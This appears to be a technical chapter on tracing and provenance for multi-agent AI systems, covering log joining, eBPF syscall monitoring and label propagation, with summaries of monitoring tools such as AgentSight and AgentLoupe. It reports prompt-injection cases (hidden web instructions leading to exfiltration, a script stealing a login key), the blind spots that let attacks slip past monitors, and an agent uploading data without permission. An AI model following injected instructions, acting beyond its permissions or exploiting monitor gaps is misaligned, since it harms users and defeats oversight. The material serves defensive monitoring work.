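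| Main weakness | Leaves out every other influence | Gives no reason for the connection unless someone adds a label | Inferred edges can be wrong |

Developers disagree about where to use parents and where to use links. AAIF recommends giving each subagent its own trace, linked to the parent's. The parent's trace then serves as a short index to a run that would be unreadable as a single trace. OpenAI's example puts everything in one trace, which is simpler to search. Sometimes configuration alone determines the choice. If a request carries trace context in several formats, software from the monitoring company Datadog checks them in a set order, uses the first valid one as the parent and turns any other valid ones into links, so a parent edge in such a record doesn't mean the parent mattered more than the linked spans.

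For most companies, it is probably sensible to record which agent started which as a tree, to record messages as links, and to build a graph for files and memory afterwards. The graph takes the most work, and an investigator may need it for only a few runs.

If a trace doesn't record a link between two agents, it is hard to infer the link from the system's design, because the same system can run differently each time. Moshkovich and colleagues gave an agent-based calculator 50 problems, five times each. Its accuracy on problems in ordinary mathematical notation was the same every time, but the number of model calls varied between runs, with a standard deviation that averaged 45% of the mean. In their survey of 38 practitioners, 77% had trouble diagnosing root causes.

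### How links break

If B starts another agent from a shell and the environment variable doesn't reach it, the new agent's first span has no parent and a new trace identifier. The spans under it are linked correctly, so a trace viewer shows two complete trees with no sign that they belong together. If the parent's record is lost instead, the child's span lists a parent, but no span with that identifier exists. An investigator should search both for spans whose listed parent is missing and for traces that begin without a known request.

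If a trace begins on the same machine while B is running a shell command, it could be the missing child trace. The match is fairly reliable when only one such command is running, but when 20 subagents run commands at once, several of those commands will be running when the trace begins. The operating system's record of which program started which would show which command the trace came from.

Two systems can also fail to connect because they use different header formats. The result is again two apparently complete trees, but this failure recurs at every call between the same two services. Elastic, another monitoring company, advises customers who mix its older format with OpenTelemetry's to keep sending both until they finish switching.

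### Five agents with five logs

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that omits the links between agents by design. An engineer asks for a chart or a cost analysis in plain words, and an orchestrator passes parts of the work to specialised agents. Five agents have tracing: the orchestrator and the agents for queries, schema mapping (matching up the data formats of different products), charts and data retention. Each records its model and tool calls in its own log, using software based on OpenTelemetry.

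The agents exchange tasks over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, but the system doesn't pass the trace context with the tasks. To follow a request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent it reached. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the context over A2A would let the engineer follow the request directly.

Until then, an engineer needs something else that appears in both logs. The A2A task identifier would work well if both agents recorded it. The text and time of the request are less reliable, because two engineers might ask for the same chart in the same minute.

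Even a perfect join would leave a gap, because the system's sixth agent, which generates schemas, isn't among the five with tracing. In the paper's example of a cost analysis, this agent acts right after the orchestrator splits up the request, so the joined record would be missing one of the first steps. Siddharth and colleagues tested how well the agents did their jobs, but not how often someone could follow a request through the logs.

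A join can also lose individual log lines. According to *OpenTelemetry Integration* by Apollo GraphQL, Apollo's MCP server adds a trace identifier only to lines written while a span is open. A search by trace identifier will therefore miss a warning logged between requests, even if that warning explains why the next request failed.

### Clocks that disagree

Joining logs by time relies on the machines' clocks agreeing. If A's machine records that the call to B began at 10:00:00 and returned at 10:00:20, while B's machine records that B ran from 09:59:58 to 10:00:15, B seems to have started before A called it.

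This impossible order can help to correct the times. B must have started after the call began and finished before it returned. If B's clock differs from A's by *d* seconds, with a negative number meaning that B's is behind, then:

- B started after the call began, so −2 − *d* ≥ 0, and *d* is at most −2.
- B finished before the call returned, so 15 − *d* ≤ 20, and *d* is at least −5.

B's clock was therefore between 2 and 5 seconds behind A's, assuming the difference stayed constant during the call. If B's log records that B edited a file at 10:00:10, the edit happened between 10:00:12 and 10:00:15 by A's clock. If another agent on A's machine edited the same file at 10:00:13, these times don't show which edit came last. Smaller differences between clocks are more dangerous because they can reverse the apparent order of two events without producing anything that looks impossible.

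A logical clock avoids part of the problem by using a counter. Each agent adds one to its counter at every event and sends the current value with each message. The recipient moves its own counter past that value, so receiving a message always has a higher number than sending it. This reliably orders events connected by messages, but not two edits by agents that never communicated.

### Logs that change format

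Companies often have to rely on the logs an agent's vendor provides. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) notes that these logs are incomplete and that vendors change their format without notice. If an update renames the field that marks the start of a subagent, the company's software may stop finding subagents while still reading tool calls correctly. The recorded number of subagents would then fall to zero on the day of the update. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) notes that an empty display can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The version of the logging software is therefore worth checking first.

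Adding tracing code directly to each agent framework is also a lot of work, and someone has to update the code whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test of whether a team of agents can write much of this code, with engineers reviewing the plan and the result.

### Building a graph from a vendor's logs

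Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, designed Soei to build a provenance graph without any changes to the agents. It works as follows:

1. An adapter reads the vendor's session log and converts each entry to a common format. It labels entries in an unfamiliar format "unknown" and does not guess what they mean.
2. Soei matches each request to change something with the result. An edit counts only if the log shows that it succeeded.
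3. A filter removes prompts, messages, commands and file contents, and replaces file paths with hashes.
4. Soei saves the remaining events in a ledger and builds a graph of sessions, activities, files, tasks, claims and proofs.
5. Whenever a session reads a file, Soei finds the latest successful edit to the same path. If another session made that edit, Soei links the two sessions.

They tested a prototype on 45 real sessions of GitHub Copilot's agent in the VS Code editor. These were all the sessions available on one author's workstation, from April to October 2026, and contained 20,577 tool executions. Matching requests with results showed that 40 of 3,548 edit requests (1.1%) never succeeded. Software that recorded edits when the agent requested them would have listed all 40 as done.

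Soei found 292 cases in which one session read a file that another had edited, connecting 24 pairs of sessions. Khan and Kumar K S compared these pairs with those found by a simpler rule, which connects two sessions if one starts within ten minutes of the other ending. The rule found seven pairs, including six of the 24. It missed the other 18 because the median delay between the edit and the read was 8.8 days, and only 4.5% of the cases fell within ten minutes.

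That is good evidence against joining sessions by time alone, but weaker evidence that Soei's links are right. Nobody checked the 24 pairs independently, so the comparison shows only how well the timing rule agrees with Soei. The prototype identifies files by path and doesn't compare their contents, so if a script overwrites a file between one session's edit and another's read, Soei may attribute its contents to the wrong session. A session that reads a file also may not use anything in it.

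The paper does report an audit of a different part of the graph, which connects an agent's claim to have finished with evidence that it checked its work. In about 25% of the stretches of work in which the agent edited code, Soei found no check after the last edit. One author examined 30 stretches that Soei had labelled unchecked and 30 that it had labelled checked, and agreed with 25 labels in the first group and 29 in the second. Correcting for the labelling errors gives an estimated unchecked share of 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. The prototype counts a check even if it failed, so "checked" here does not mean that the code worked.

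All of this comes from one developer and one product. Adapters for Claude Code, Codex and other agents were still planned, as were the logical clocks needed to combine logs from several machines.

The method could also miss links in the sales report example. The session log would record C's edit to the instruction file, but A's harness loads that file automatically, which may not count as a read. The log, like B's transcript, would probably omit the files that B's script created. Soei's graph would then have no node for the helper and nothing to connect the program C scheduled to the agent that built it.

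## Observing the programs an agent writes

To fill the gap that B's script leaves in the session log, B can write logging code into the script and the helper so that they record their own work, or a monitor can watch both programs from the operating system.

A program's own log can include details that a monitor can't see. For example, the helper might write `02:00:01 deleted 4000 rows from sales, older than 2 years, task=faster-report`, which gives the number of rows, the rule for choosing them and the task. But this line exists only if B wrote the code to produce it, and B chose what it contains.

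### Do coding agents write useful logs?

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two tests of this in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* In the first, they took 1,223 code samples from 10 open-source and 8 industrial repositories, removed the statements that produced logs, traces and metrics, and had coding agents restore them. The agents could read the rest of the repository. One prompt didn't mention logging or monitoring, another asked for them, and a third included examples from the same file.

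The placement score measures whether the agent's version has logging in the same parts of the code as the original. Where both versions have logging, the content score measures how closely the words in the logging statements match, including variable names and message text. Both are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall if the agent adds too much or too little.

| Model | No mention (placement / content) | Request (placement / content) | Examples (placement / content) |
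| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.58 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.29 | 0.63 / 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.37 |

Placement scored higher than content in all nine cases. Asking GPT-5.5 to add logging raised the number of log statements it wrote per sample from 2.1 to 4.9, but lowered both scores. Examples from the same file helped all three models. The scoring may partly explain the gap between placement and content, since a useful log message gets little credit if its wording differs from the original.

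The second test avoids this problem by checking whether the logs reveal real failures. Each model wrote 200 systems made up of small services, and Tao and colleagues injected 13 kinds of fault, such as stopping a service, slowing the database or shifting the clock. Of the 1,615 faults planned for each model, the logs contained explicit evidence of 4.95% for GPT-5.5, 6.32% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.99% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Depending on the model, 23% to 32% of the systems did not run at all. Excluding these raises the figures to 6.56%, 8.28% and 20.62%.

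Most systems wrote logs, but these mainly recorded routine requests. Faults that produce their own error message were the easiest to find. The logs revealed 27% of cases in which another service returned an error, but only about 1% of clock shifts. Written guidelines based on about 200 real fixes raised GPT-5.5's overall figure to 13.62%, but raised the other two models' figures by less than three percentage points.

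These figures are low, but the test had no human-written systems for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better people would do. Some faults may also have had little effect on the system. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the worst of the three at restoring human-written logging but the best at revealing faults, which suggests that similarity to human logging is a poor measure of usefulness.

In real projects, agents rarely receive instructions about logging. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 code changes proposed by agents with 3,276 proposed by people. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 45 of the 77 repositories with any logging changes. When a task description included a logging instruction, the agent followed it in only 5 of 15 cases. When a repository's instruction file included a request for more logging, agents complied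 in 3 of 36 cases, although some may never have loaded the file. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to agents' logging.

Neither study covers the problem in the sales report. The deletion succeeded, so a helper that logged every error might still have left no record of it. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks that block code without adequate logging. Such a check could work well for a program that runs every night, like the helper, but B's Python script ran once in the middle of a task and would probably never have gone through the check.

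### System calls and the process tree

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to the disk, the network and other hardware. An ordinary program can calculate with its own memory, but for almost anything else it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The program supplies a number that identifies the operation and some arguments, such as a file's path. The kernel checks the program's permissions, carries out the operation and returns a result. On most Linux PCs and servers, call 257 (`openat`) opens a file, call 59 (`execve`) runs a program and call 42 (`connect`) opens a network connection.

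Python and Rust have different commands for opening a file, but on Linux both normally call `openat`, so one monitor can follow both B's script and the helper.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, reduce a program's dealings with the kernel to six basic operations:

- **Fork:** a process, which is a running program, makes a copy of itself.
- **Exec:** a process replaces its program with another one.
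- **Exit:** a process ends.
- **Read:** a process gets data from a file.
- **Write:** a process puts data into a file.
- **Rename:** a process changes a file's name or location.

One program usually starts another by combining fork and exec. When B's shell runs Python, the shell copies itself with fork, and the copy loads Python with exec. The kernel gives each process a number and keeps track of its parent. These links form a process tree, which here runs from B's harness to the shell, Python and the Rust compiler. Linux reuses process numbers, so a lasting record also needs each process's start time.

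### Watching the kernel with eBPF

Linux has several tools for recording system calls. An older one, the audit subsystem, logs each call that matches its rules. Many newer monitors use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to particular events. For example, a program could run whenever a process opens a file and record the process number and the file's path.

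A faulty program inside the kernel could crash the machine, so the kernel checks each eBPF program before loading it. According to *eBPF Documentation*, the program must not harm the system and must always finish, and the process that loads it normally needs special privileges. After the check, the kernel translates the program into the processor's instructions. An eBPF program can keep information between events in tables called maps and pass records through a buffer to an ordinary program that stores or analyses them.

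What a record means depends on where the eBPF program attaches. A program that runs at the start of a system call records an attempt, which the kernel may refuse. Cui and colleagues attach theirs to the end of file operations and record only those that succeeded. This prevents a false link between an agent and a file it tried but failed to read. Failed attempts may still be useful to an investigator if the record labels them as failures.

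### The system calls behind the sales report

The table below lists the main calls that B's script and the helper would make. The times and process numbers are invented. A real compilation would involve many more calls, mostly to load libraries.

| Time | Process | Parent | System calls | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:05:10 | 4101, shell | B's harness | `execve` | Starts a shell to run `python3 build_helper.py` |
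| 14:05:10 | 4102, Python | 4101 | `execve` | Starts the script |
| 14:05:11 | 4102, Python | 4101 | `openat`, `write` | Creates `helper.rs`, the Rust source code |
| 14:05:11 | 4103, Rust compiler | 4102 | `execve`, `openat`, `read` | Starts and reads `helper.rs` |
| 14:05:14 | 4104, linker | 4103 | `execve`, `openat`, `write` | Creates the finished program, `helper` |
| 02:00:00 | 9350, helper | The scheduler | `execve` | Starts the helper |
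| 02:00:00 | 9350, helper | The scheduler | `connect` | Connects to 10.0.0.5, port 5432 |
| 02:00:01 | 9350, helper | The scheduler | `write` | Sends 212 encrypted bytes |

The first five rows connect the finished helper to B's harness through an unbroken chain of processes. The last three show that the helper contacted the database and sent something, but not that it deleted 4,000 rows from it. Most monitors also don't save the contents of files. If the script deleted `helper.rs` after compiling it, the record would show that the file had existed but not what it contained.

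*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example involving theft. An agent follows an instruction to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. Its transcript contains one successful tool call, but the system calls show the script starting the program `curl`, which opens the user's private login key and connects to `drop.example.net`. In a real run of a harmless task, a single piece of Python code in the transcript made 35 connections to a publishing database to look up seven titles.

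AgentSpy runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and checks its system calls against fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. In a test with planted malicious scripts, the agent carried out the harmful action in 18 runs. AgentSpy detected 14 of these and raised no alarms in the other 32 runs.

The monitoring caused no statistically significant slowdown in any of 12 comparisons, nine with the audit subsystem and three with eBPF. However, each condition had only ten runs, so unless a slowdown was large, it would have been hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between an agent's runs.

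### How AgentSight connects model replies to system calls

The records so far link the command to B's harness but don't include the model's reply that led to it. AgentSight collects the replies and the system calls separately, then joins them.

AgentSight starts with the traffic between the agent and the model. The agent encrypts this traffic, so it can't be read from the network. But before encryption, the agent passes the readable text to an encryption library, usually through a function called `SSL_write`, and it gets the decrypted reply from `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to these two functions and copies the text as it passes through. Replies often arrive in pieces, so AgentSight reassembles them.

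AgentSight also records events in the kernel, including program launches, file opens and network connections. Other software on the machine produces many of the same events, so a filter inside the kernel keeps only those from the agent and its descendant processes.

To link a model reply to the events it caused, AgentSight uses three clues:

- **Process descent:** the process that acted is a descendant of the agent.
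- **Time:** the event came soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

All three clues would link B's reply to the shell that ran `build_helper.py`. The clues for the linker are weaker, because it started four seconds later and its arguments may not appear in the reply. Process descent still shows that the linker came from B's harness, but not which of B's replies led to it.

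Finally, a second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, reads the combined record and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

*AgentSight* reports three case studies:

- **A hidden instruction:** An agent building a program followed a link to a web page with hidden instructions, then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task.
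- **A repeated error:** A research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. The second model identified the loop and its cause.
- **Six agents working together:** AgentSight recorded 3,153 events after merging. They showed that some agents were waiting for others and retrying because of locked files.

These cases show that the combined record can be useful, but they do not show how often AgentSight's links or the second model's conclusions are right. The paper does not report how often harmless runs trigger false alarms. Bühler and colleagues also warn that text in a tool's output can mislead a model that reads it as part of a transcript. The hidden instructions that fooled the first agent could therefore also mislead the second model.

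Monitoring seems to slow agents only slightly. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time an agent took to explore a repository, 4.9% to writing code and 0.4% to compiling, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar tasks, also averaging 2.9%. But the teams ran each task only three times for AgentSight and five for AgentLoupe, and an agent's running time can easily vary by more than these differences. The results are therefore good evidence against a large slowdown, but they don't measure its size precisely.

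According to *AgentSight*'s current documentation, its eBPF features need administrator access. Some agents, including Claude Code, have the encryption library built into their program file, so AgentSight has to find the library's functions there. It can't capture the Cursor editor's model traffic with eBPF, so it reads Cursor's session files instead. The captured data can include prompts and the headers of web requests, so the record needs the same protection as a transcript.

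### When ExecWeave leaves a link out

Suppose B and another subagent in the same harness both run `python3 build_helper.py` at almost the same time. B's command may then match either process equally well by descent, time and arguments. Wong and Chen designed ExecWeave to leave out links that are ambiguous in this way.

ExecWeave keeps what the agent reported separate from what was observed on the machine. To connect a reported command to a process, it compares the command's program name and arguments with those of processes that started afterwards. By default it searches for up to three seconds, but stops earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent issues another command. It adds a link only if exactly one process fits, and marks that link as inferred and non-causal.

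Each link also affects a grade for the strength of the evidence:

| Grade | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A | A system call record that identifies the process and marks the relation as causal |
| B | The same kind of relation, based on periodic checks of running processes |
| C | An event observed during the session, or a relation marked as non-causal |
| D | An inferred link |
| U | Missing or unclassified evidence |

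A conclusion gets the grade of its weakest link. In the sales report, the chain from the shell to the finished helper might get an A. The link from B's tool call to the shell is inferred, so the conclusion that B's tool call produced the helper would get a D. An investigator can use the low grade to see which link to check, but it doesn't make the conclusion unlikely.

Wong and Chen tested the linking rule on artificial records. When several processes fitted a command, ExecWeave added no link, as intended, while a rule that always chose the nearest process made false links. When they removed the correct process from the record and left one similar process, ExecWeave could wrongly link the command to the similar one. A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did just as well, so these tests provide no evidence that the more elaborate matching is worthwhile.

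ExecWeave's portable collector, which also supports Windows and macOS, checks for running processes at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and finishes between two checks. If a process lasts *L* milliseconds and the checks come every *I* milliseconds, the chance of catching it should be roughly *L*/*I*, up to a maximum of 1. In one test, processes lasted about 263 milliseconds and the collector checked every 500. The formula gives 53%, and the collector caught 13 of 30, or 43%. With the same interval, it caught none of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. An eBPF program avoids this problem because it runs when the event happens, although a full buffer can still lose records.

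The portable collector also increased the median running time by 409%, 85% and 62% on three workloads that mainly wrote files and started processes. The 409% increase was on a very short task, which went from about 0.09 to 0.47 seconds. Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so the percentage increase would probably be smaller in ordinary use, but Wong and Chen did not measure this.

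ExecWeave also recorded one real run, in which several agents held a group chat using a model on the same computer. It captured all four model requests and replies, but it linked every agent to the same process. The agents' framework ran them all inside one program, so the process tree did not distinguish them.

### What system calls leave out

System calls don't show the purpose of an action. All four attacks that AgentSpy missed involved a script that added a malicious destination to the settings of Git, a tool for managing code. The agent was allowed to edit files in that folder and never sent anything to the new destination, so the change looked like ordinary work. Bao and colleagues note that adding a scheduled job can likewise be harmless or malicious, depending on what the user asked for.

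One way to record purpose is to make the agent declare it. In *EPISTEME* (2026), agents label every tool call with a type, such as collecting information, testing a hypothesis or changing something. Over 400 runs, they labelled 96.3% of 3,714 shell commands as read-only. These labels are self-reported, but system calls could help check them. If B labelled its build command as read-only, the record of Python creating `helper.rs` would contradict it. Some mismatches would be innocent, since running a program's tests often creates temporary files.

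Calculations inside a process are also invisible, including how the script used the files it read. A monitor may leave out some of the calls a process makes. To keep its logs manageable, AgentSpy skips many frequent calls, including most operations on files that are already open. Its logs can therefore show that a program opened a file for writing without showing each change.

When an agent does work on another machine, the local record shows only a network connection. Bühler and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without permission to get a web address it could cite. A local monitor could have recorded the connection, but finding out who later read the data would require the site's own logs.

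A monitor that follows one agent's process tree will also miss programs that start outside it. The machine's scheduler starts the helper at 02:00, so it is not a descendant of B or C. AgentSight's filter would leave out the helper's connection to the database. Even without the filter, the connection would come hours after the model replies, too late for a half-second window. AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden address this by marking the files that an agent writes, so that the mark can pass to a program that uses them later.

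## Following effects that outlast the program that caused them

B's script finished building the helper at 14:05, and the scheduler started it at 02:00, almost twelve hours later. Process descent and timing, two of the clues *AgentSight* uses, therefore can't link the helper to an agent.

Two files, the helper that B's script built and the schedule that C edited, connect the afternoon's activity to the night's. Label propagation relies on files like these. A monitor marks a process with a label for its origin and copies the label to whatever the process affects. The label stays on a file even when no agent is running.

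### How a label reaches the database

A monitor of this kind needs roughly four rules:

- A new process takes the label of the process that started it.
- A file takes the label of a process that writes to it.
- A process takes the label of a file that it reads or runs.
- A network connection takes the label of a process that sends data through it, and a receiving process on the same machine takes the label from the connection.

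Suppose A, B and C all run inside one harness, and the monitor creates label 17 when the harness sends the user's request to the model. The label would spread like this:

| Event | What takes label 17 | Where the label comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harness sends the request to the model | The harness | The monitor creates it |
| B runs the script | The shell, then Python | The harness |
| Python writes the source code | `helper.rs` | Python |
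| Python starts the compiler, which starts the linker | The compiler and the linker | Python, and also `helper.rs` |
| The linker writes the finished program | `helper` | The linker |
| C adds the nightly job | The schedule file | The program C used to edit it |
| The scheduler reads the schedule | The scheduler | The schedule file |
| The scheduler starts the helper at 02:00 | The helper's process | The scheduler, and also `helper` |
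| The helper connects to the database | The connection | The helper's process |

The label stops at the network because the database runs on another machine. To link the connection to the 4,000 rows, an investigator has to find the connection's address and port in the database's log.

A label gives only the origin of an effect, so the monitor also has to log each transfer to record the route. An investigator can then work back from the connection, through the table, to the request.

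### AgentLoupe starts a new label at each prompt

Older monitors also copied labels between processes and files, but they couldn't read the encrypted traffic between an agent and its model, so they treated everything in a session as having one origin. Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe to start a label at the prompt. It copies the text at the encryption library, as AgentSight does, and recognises prompts and replies by keywords near the start of each message. When a process sends an independent prompt, AgentLoupe labels the sending thread with a new number. The label spreads by rules much like the four above.

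Bao and colleagues say that each label identifies one interaction with the model. In their first test, however, five interactions shared a label, so a label may cover a prompt and the model calls that follow from it. If so, an investigator would have to read the recorded replies to find the one that led to a particular action.

Without a limit, old labels would spread to all later work. When the new session of A starts on the second day, it reads the instruction file, which has label 17 because C edited it. If the session kept that label, everything the user asked for that day would look like part of the previous day's request. When the new prompt arrives, AgentLoupe creates a new label, say 31, and records a link from 31 to 17. It also prevents an older label from replacing a newer one, and a label from one session from replacing another session's label. It logs these blocked transfers so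 that an investigator can still see that two pieces of work came into contact.

The link from 31 to 17 shows that the session opened a file that earlier work had changed. Finding the line that C added requires saved versions of the file.

Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two cases that closely resemble the delayed effects in the sales report:

- **A scheduled job:** An agent wrote a script and scheduled it. The scheduler later ran the script, which opened a network connection. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and traced the connection back to the work that produced the script.
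- **An altered instruction file:** One session changed an instruction file, and a later session read the file and followed the new instruction. AgentLoupe recorded 126 log entries in two chains and linked the chains through the file.

They also measured how much AgentLoupe slows an agent down, with and without the labels, and ran AgentSight on the same tasks.

| Task | Time without monitoring | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without labels | AgentLoupe with labels |
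| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring a repository | 167.14 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling | 23.00 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

With labels, AgentLoupe's average slowdown is 6.7%. Almost all of the slowdown in the compiling task comes from the labels, which makes sense because a compiler opens and writes many files. The −0.1% suggests that small differences could be due to chance.

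### Agent-Warden links too much on purpose

Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, follows only processes and ordinary files. It has four rules:

1. A new process takes its parent's mark, and a process that switches to another program keeps its mark.
2. A file takes the mark of a process that writes to it, and keeps the mark if someone renames it.
3. A process takes the mark of a file that it reads.
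4. When a process ends, its parent takes its mark.

The mark is a single bit: 1 for anything connected to a monitored agent and 0 for everything else. After each event,

new mark of the recipient = old mark of the recipient OR mark of the source.

No event turns a 1 back into a 0, so marks can only accumulate. The mark doesn't identify a prompt, and Agent-Warden doesn't read model traffic. An investigator has to use Agent-Warden's log of individual transfers to find the agent process where a chain began.

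The rule about processes that end creates some false links by design. Suppose an unmarked script runs the program `cat` to print a marked file. When `cat` ends, the script takes the mark, whether or not it uses the text. The text returns to the script through a pipe (a direct channel between two processes), which Agent-Warden doesn't monitor. Without the rule, Agent-Warden would miss the cases where the script does use the text.

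When the helper ends, its mark passes to the scheduler, and every job the scheduler starts afterwards gets it too. Cui and colleagues also warn that if a process's original parent has already ended, the mark may go to the system's service manager instead. Under the first rule, every service the manager later starts would then get the mark.

In the Agent-Warden test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two machines and two ways of storing the marks. This is good evidence that the rules work reliably in this scenario, but no other scenario was tested in these runs. The delayed read also came little more than a minute into the run, which is a much easier test than twelve hours. Agent-Warden attaches a file's mark to the kernel's in-memory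 record of that file, so the mark disappears if the machine restarts or the kernel drops the record to free memory. The kernel could easily drop the record of a helper that nobody uses all afternoon.

Agent-Warden might lose the sales report's trail in other ways too. It doesn't detect file writes made through memory mapping, which some linkers use, so the finished helper might never get a mark. The published rules also don't include one that gives a process the mark of the program file it runs, so the helper might have a mark only because the scheduler had read C's entry. The trail would end at the helper in any case, since Agent-Warden doesn't follow network connections.

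The slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5% on a workload that repeated a cycle of process and file operations 1,000 times. On the faster machine, it was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Dependency explosion

Once the scheduler has label 17, it may pass the label to every job it starts, including the other job that connected to the database at 02:00. An investigator could still use the transfer log to tell the two jobs apart, because only the helper also took the label from a program file that B's script had built. But an investigator who looked only at the labels would again be unable to tell them apart.

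A monitor records what a process reads and writes but not what happens in between, so it has to treat every output as possibly dependent on every earlier input. If a process reads 50 files and then writes 50, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible links, which is a small case of dependency explosion. If each output came from just one input, 50 of those links are real and the other 98% are false.

The order of events rules out some links, but often not enough. If the process alternated between reading a file and writing one, the first output could depend on one input, the second on two, and so on:

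1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 possible links.

About 96% of them would still be false.

Lee, Zhang and Xu give a web browser example in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. In 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and viewed 14 emails, one of which led to a malicious download. The graph of system calls had 354 edges, and any of 225 connections could have been the source of the file. Choosing the connection closest in time would have wrongly identified Google as the source.

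The numbers get much worse on a busy machine. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that these graphs can have over a million edges, and cites a survey in which technical managers wanted roughly 10 to 100. *HADES* (2024) describes the same problem between machines when a monitor treats every network connection as a link. For example, if the sales database had its own labelling monitor, the server could take label 17 from the helper and pass it to everything it wrote afterwards, for anyone.

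Lee and colleagues find that short programs rarely cause the problem, because they usually do one thing and stop. B's script and the helper are therefore fairly safe. The problem usually comes from programs that keep running, such as the scheduler, the database server and the agent's own harness.

### Splitting a process into units of work

One remedy is to divide a long-running process into smaller units. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running programs and found that all had a main loop that handles one event or request at a time. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit, so an output can depend only on inputs from the same unit or from units that passed work to it. In the browser example, this reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and led to the right email.

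BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made their logs about 12% larger. Its main drawback is that someone has to run each program on sample tasks to find its loops, then modify the program to mark where each unit starts and ends. In *Rain*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2017) object that this work has to be repeated whenever the program changes, and that it can't cover code that a program creates as it runs.

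*ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) combines units with labels. If a unit receives data from two connections, it takes both labels, and so does any file it writes. The system updates labels as programs run but adds to the log only when a unit changes a permanent file or sends data. It produced about 13 MB of log a day, compared with a few gigabytes for BEEP, and slowed servers by less than 7% on average.

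Log size matters for delayed effects because the record of the 14:05 compilation has to survive until someone notices the missing rows. In *SoK*, Inam, Chen and colleagues tested eight methods of removing redundant entries. Combined with ordinary compression, these made logs up to 185 times smaller, but the more aggressive methods made it harder for software to detect unusual activity in the remaining entries.

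Splitting would work well for the scheduler, since one nightly job is usually unrelated to the next, but it is a poor fit for an agent's harness. Each pass of the agent's loop gives the model the context from earlier passes, so a file the agent read on pass 3 can affect a command on pass 40. Treating every pass as independent would remove real links along with the false ones. AgentLoupe splits at each new prompt and keeps a link to the old label, which seems a better compromise, although the links can add up over a long conversation.

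### Tracking data inside a process

A more exact remedy is to follow data through a program instruction by instruction, so the monitor can identify which parts of an output came from which input. This would solve the 50-file example, but it is very slow. Ji and colleagues report a slowdown of 4 to 20 times for earlier systems that track everything as it happens. Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar report 2 to 10 times in *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*.

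Ji and colleagues avoid most of this cost by doing the slow part later. Their system, RAIN, works in three steps:

1. While programs run, it records their system calls and everything else needed to repeat the run exactly, including the data they received.
2. When someone investigates, it uses the system calls to find the processes that could lie between the cause and the effect.
3. It replays only those processes, this time following the data through every instruction.

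In tests of whether one point had led to another, RAIN had to replay an average of 5.8% of the process groups active in between. Recording slowed a set of processor benchmarks by 3.22%, but slowed programs that mainly used the disk or network by up to 50%. Recording also used 2.5 to 4 GB of storage a day on a desktop computer.

The replays also showed that system calls can be unreliable evidence of a link. Across 15 queries about simulated attacks, between 29% and 91% of the links that system calls suggested were false. RAIN removed all the false links in 13 of the queries, but 23% and 13% remained in the other two.

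This would help with the programs that an agent writes. If B's script had read forty templates, a replay could show which ones contributed to `helper.rs`. It wouldn't help much with the agent's choices, because the model usually runs on the provider's machines. A local replay can show a file's text going out in a prompt and a command coming back, but not whether the text led to the command. Tracking the model's calculations wouldn't show this either. A language model calculates each reply from its entire context, so every reply would appear to depend on everything the agent had read.

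### Letting labels fade

Hossain and colleagues reduce false links by letting suspicion wear off. In their system, MORSE, one of the labels is a trust score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 is suspicious. When a process that seems harmless reads suspicious data, its score falls, then gradually recovers towards 0.75. At each regular update,

new score = *d* × old score + (1 − *d*) × 0.75,

where *d* sets the speed of recovery. With a *d* of 0.9, chosen here for illustration, a process that falls to 0 passes 0.5 again at the 11th update. The reasoning is that if bad input is going to take over a harmless program, it will probably do so soon. Scores don't recover in this way for processes that already look malicious. MORSE also weakens suspicion slightly each time a harmless process passes data on to a file.

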